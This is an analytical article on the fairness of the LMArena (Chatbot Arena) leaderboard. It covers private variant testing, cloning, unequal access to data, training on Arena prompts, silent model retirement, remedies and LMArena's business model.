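Hays and colleagues show that publishing every variant's score would not be enough to remedy selective disclosure. They study a leaderboard on which every entry is public and find that a developer can still gain by submitting clones, which are identical copies of one model. Each clone receives its own votes, giving the developer another chance at a lucky score, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The researchers call this the "lottery ticket" effect.

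A clone also changes the competition by battling the other models, but this provably has only a small effect on any one model's chances. Cloning therefore helps a model with a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, but not one that is certain to win or has no chance. In simulations based on Arena data, adding one or a few clones substantially improved the rank of some models.

Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, every model involved in the contradiction gets the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits copies A and B and ranks A first. If A scores 1069 and B 1052, A keeps its 1069. If A scores 1052 and B 1069, both get 1052. Either way, the developer's top score is the one the votes gave A, so submitting B doesn't give it a second chance at a high score. This works only if the developer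 commits to its ranking before it sees the votes.

You-Rank-We-Rank would not fix private testing by itself, since a developer could still discard its losing variants before entering the public ranking. It would also need a rule against retraction. A developer could still submit models that really do suit voters better, as LMArena would want.

Publishing the best of many variants' scores inflates the result less when the scores tend to err in the same direction. If the errors in every pair of scores have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study this effect on benchmarks with fixed questions, where sibling models often fail on the same items. They calculate that a developer choosing from 27 such variants would need the same margin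 over its rival as one choosing from 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on the correlation.

That correlation is hard to estimate. In one family of small models, Yang and Chen measured 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the average score that a leaderboard would rank by. The discount also applies less to the Arena, where different visitors test the variants with different prompts, so the chance errors in the variants' scores are closer to independent, as in the 50-variant calculation.

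This bias also arises without hidden variants, because the top score on any leaderboard is the highest of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that the two models tied for first on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test, had scores 0.9 percentage points too high. That is more than the median improvement of 0.8 points each time the record rose in 2025. Their correction repeatedly draws smaller samples of the tasks, ranks the models again, and measures how far each sample's winner exceeds its own score on all the tasks. In a check on 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A similar correction for private testing would need the losing variants' results, which outsiders don't have.

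### The remedies, and what LMArena adopted

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to permanently publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Publishing the scores would let readers see how many variants a developer had tested and take that into account when judging a score. It would also require lifting the LMSYS rule against listing unreleased models.

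With a cap of three, luck would add about 5 points on average instead of 14 in the example of equal variants. The cap is also the only proposal that directly limits selection for voters' taste. But a lab could easily evade a cap on simultaneous tests by testing three variants, then three more. Elsewhere, "The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes a cap for each model launch, which would prevent this.

LMArena chose to label the scores. In its reply, it planned to mark a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to keep the mark until 2,000 new votes came in after the release. The "preliminary" mark that LMArena (2026) now uses has no minimum number of tested models. This improves on the original plan, because a developer with 10 variants can already expect to gain nearly 10 points by luck.

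A label warns readers but doesn't change the score. Ranking a released model only on fresh votes would remove the luck entirely but would delay the ranking. In its 2025 plan, LMArena called for "additional" votes and did not mention discarding the earlier ones. If the old votes still count, some of the excess will remain in the score after the label is removed.

LMArena did not ban retraction or set a fixed cap. Its current rules still let developers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", and a private test may end after as few as 1,000 votes. With that few votes, the best of 50 equally good variants would be expected to score about 25 points too high, compared with 14 after 3,000 votes.

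## Unequal access to voters' prompts and battles

Private testing gives a lab data as well as scores. A lab that serves its model through its own API can log the prompt from every battle the model is in. Singh and colleagues argue that a few large companies received far more of this data than anyone else and could use it to train models for the Arena.

A lab collects more prompts when it has more variants on the site, when the site picks its models more often, and when its models stay in rotation longer. As Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. If an open-weight model runs on another company's servers, its developer doesn't see the prompts and has to ask LMArena for data. Under the 2024 rules, the developer could get at most 20% of that model's battles.

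A lab's servers receive the prompts sent to its models, but only LMArena can supply the votes and the rival models' answers. Cohere had logged about 567,000 requests from the Arena by spring 2025 but had received only 43,729 battles with votes. The big labs therefore had a larger advantage in knowing what visitors ask than in knowing which answers they prefer.

### Who received how much

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share from the number of battles its public models had fought. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Their figures by type of licence, with a simple average added, are:

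| Type of model | Public models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

A typical proprietary model got about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one, so part of the gap between the totals exists because there were more proprietary models. A company's size also mattered more than its models' licence. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta together had 62.8% of the data, although Meta's models are open-weight.

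These are shares of model appearances, and each prompt produces two appearances. With random pairing, a developer with 20.4% of appearances would see about 37% of all prompts. The estimates also exclude private tests and count prompts toward open-weight developers' shares even when an outside host may have received them. Both choices probably make the gap look smaller than it was.

LMArena objected to the figure for open-source models, which was 8.8% in the version it answered. It put open models at 40.9% and said the calculation left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The two sides mostly used different definitions. Singh and colleagues count a model as fully open-source if it has a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and they class Llama and Gemma, whose licences carry more conditions, as open-weight. Together the two groups have 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

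However, the match may be partly a coincidence. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena describes its figure as the share of battles "involving an open model". If open models accounted for 38.6% of appearances and pairing were random, about 62% of battles would involve at least one. Taken literally, LMArena's 41% would mean that open models accounted for only about 23% of appearances, which would strengthen the critics' case.

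Sampling rates, the share of a day's battles in which a model takes part, varied even more. In the battles that the researchers' script collected, the highest daily rate for any model was 34% at both OpenAI and Google, 22% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka, a small startup. Both 34% figures come from small samples, 34 of 100 battles for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 52 of 152 for a private Google model code-named "enigma". A second private Google model appeared in 24% of the battles sampled on the same day as enigma.

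Comparing developers by their highest daily rate inflates the figures for those with many models, since each model and each day offers another chance of a high rate. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. LMArena says it shows new models more often so that their scores settle quickly, and the best models more often because visitors want to use them. Singh and colleagues call the rates "often entirely inconsistent" with the stated policy, but in an appendix they attribute high rates to extra weight for new and top-ten models.

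Giving new models extra weight makes statistical sense because they have the fewest votes. Showing the leaders more often mainly pleases visitors, and it gives the labs already at the top more data they can use to stay there.

### Open to all, known to some

Singh and colleagues describe an "unstated policy" that let selected companies test many variants privately. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

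The researchers' count supports part of this reply. They list OpenAI among the main beneficiaries of private testing but found only three private OpenAI variants, compared with six from Cohere. Nvidia, Alibaba and Reka also had private models, so the practice extended well beyond a few large companies.

But Cohere's nine tests are weak evidence that everyone knew the rules. Cohere had run no private tests until its complaint about sampling led it to discover the practice, and some of the tests LMArena cites were the researchers' own experiments. The tests show that LMArena let a developer test privately when it asked, but not that developers knew they could ask.

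The 2024 LMSYS policy didn't mention testing several variants at once, so developers would not have learned from it that they could. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and infer that only some developers had been told. That inference is shaky, since a university group may have only one model to test. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, LMArena argued that a developer is not treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more tests. This is a good answer if both developers knew they could submit more.

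On this evidence, LMArena did not reserve private testing for favourites. But developers had to learn informally about the most valuable feature of its testing rule, and companies in regular contact with the site were more likely to hear about it. Because testing was "subject to capacity", LMArena also decided whose tests to run when it couldn't run them all.

### What training on Arena data can do

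Unequal access to Arena data affects the rankings only if training on it helps. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, each on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128). The share of examples from Arena battles was 0% for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data.

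They then ran the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the Arena's team had selected from visitors' submissions. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
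| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. If the judge's choices were Arena votes, this rise would equal about 205 points, and about 154 of those points came with the first 30% of Arena data.

LMArena objects that the experiment didn't measure human votes. ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so in LMArena's view the experiment doesn't support any claim about gains on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the live rankings. However, a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that the two will still move together after somebody trains on Arena data, and Goodhart warned against assuming that they will. A high correlation between rankings is also little help in estimating how many points a gain on ArenaHard would be worth with human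 voters.

Some of the gain may come from training on ordinary chat of any kind, because the copy without Arena data learned from a mixture that included plenty of mathematics and code. A copy trained on conversations from another chat site would have separated this effect from the effect of Arena data in particular.

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. The scores do suggest that Arena data added no general knowledge, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure whether the model got better at conversation outside the Arena. Testing that would have required open-ended prompts from different users. The dip at 30% may also be noise, since there was only one training run at each setting.

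The experiment makes it plausible that a lab with plenty of Arena data could improve substantially on the kind of prompt Arena visitors write, but it can't show that any lab did. Singh and colleagues call it likely that some lab did, given the stakes. They note that a lab could benefit without training on the prompts directly, for example by using them to decide how much coding or Russian to include in its own data. LMArena has never treated such use as misconduct, and says it shares data with developers to help them improve their models.

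### How far the prompts repeat

The Arena relied on visitors asking new things to guard against memorisation. Singh and colleagues checked how often prompts were repeated, using 197,217 single-turn conversations from Cohere's logs, dated November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% in an average month and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and including very close paraphrases raised the share to 9%.

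LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and presents similar evidence more favorably. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. Many of the repeats were greetings, stock puzzles such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", or prompts that one visitor tried in several battles. LMArena removes duplicate greetings before calculating the rankings. The two studies measured similarity differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but neither supports the idea that nearly every prompt is new.

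Prompts that repeat from one month to the next matter most to a lab preparing for next month's voters, but they can explain only a modest gain. Suppose 9% of prompts are near-copies of ones the lab has seen. If its model wins all of those battles and half of the rest, its overall win rate is 54.5%, a gain of about 31 rating points. If it wins a more realistic 60% of the near-copy battles, the gain is about 6 points. Consistent with this, LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that about 9% of the prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates, and that removing them did not significantly change its win rate.

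A lab probably gains more from learning what kinds of questions visitors ask than from memorising particular ones. Arena prompts are not representative of prompts in general. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix also changes quickly. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024 and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. To follow such changes, a lab needs a steady supply of fresh prompts, which old public releases can't provide.

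### Models that stop playing

The changing mix of prompts causes a different problem for models that have left the rotation. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although LMArena's code listed only 47 models as retired. They describe all 205 as silently retired, but their breakdown by licence implies that about 38 were on LMArena's list, so about 167 dropped out without notice.

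Nearly 90% of open models were retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. This difference is smaller than the one in data shares, but open models also received notice less often. The official list included 30% of the proprietary models and only 2.4% of the open-weight ones.

A retired model keeps the score it earned on old prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated the consequences with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Model D is poor at the first task, losing to B 90% of the time and to C 70%, but good at the second, beating B 80% of the time and C 90%. Only A beats D at both. The simulation runs for 2,000 battles, mostly on the first task in the first half and on the second task in the second half.

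When all four models play throughout, D's late wins raise its own score and lower those of B and C. They also make A's wins over D count for more, because D is now a stronger opponent. If D is removed halfway through, it keeps the low score from its bad first half, B and C avoid their later losses to D, and A's wins over D count for too little. The final order of all four models changes, although only D was removed early.

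LMArena's reweighting of votes can correct for battles that are rare, but it can't supply results for battles that never took place.

The simulation shows that the fault is possible, but it doesn't measure how large it was on the real site. Singh and colleagues chose win rates that reverse sharply between tasks, and few real models are likely to differ that much. The only direct check was small but reassuring. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues brought back a version of GPT-4 that had been out of the Arena for about five months, collected 1,000 new votes, and found that it still performed well.

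The distortion, whatever its size, comes from how LMArena runs the site. It would occur even if no lab tried to raise its score, so it isn't an example of Goodhart's law.

### What LMArena changed

LMArena largely accepted the criticism of how it retired models. It promised to mark retired models, and under the mid-2025 policy it began a public list of them on 15 June 2025, which its *Leaderboard Changelog* still points to. It did not adopt the researchers' proposal to retire the bottom 30% of each licence group separately. That would have protected open models, but it might have kept some that visitors liked less than the proprietary models it removed. The current rules still let LMArena retire a model when, for example, a newer version exists or several developers offer something cheaper and better.

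Sampling is now "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. The April 2026 version gave extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of such adjustments. The current text omits the example but still allows adjustments. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and account for up to 40% of all appearances.

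LMArena first became more open with its data, then vaguer about what it would share. In mid-2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, but not all the prompts, and that July it released 140,000 conversations (LMArena, 2025). Under the current rules, it promises only "a fraction" of the data. It also gives developers conversation data from their private tests, without the 20% limit in the older rules.

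Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argued for releasing all of the Arena's data, which would remove the large labs' head start. LMSYS had earlier defended its 20% limit as a protection against overfitting, and full release would let every lab train on the Arena's prompts. This would make the contest fairer between labs but might make the scores a worse guide to how models perform elsewhere. Small developers would gain most, provided they could afford to use the data.

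### Who pays for the leaderboard

In its 2024 policy, LMSYS wrote that the Arena relied only on unconditional gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits. In May 2025, within weeks of the dispute, LMArena raised $100 million as a company, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). That September, it began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to refine their models.

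LMArena's business has grown fast. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, though the company's chief executive acknowledged that this was based on usage and not recurring. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

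The paid service can't have caused the sampling or retirement patterns that Singh and colleagues found, because it didn't exist until after their data end in April 2025. They also don't allege that anyone paid for a better rank. But LMArena now earns money from companies it ranks, and usage-based revenue can fall as soon as a large customer loses interest. Outsiders can use published votes to recalculate the scores, but not to check how LMArena allots capacity for private tests, adjusts sampling or decides how much conversation data each developer receives.
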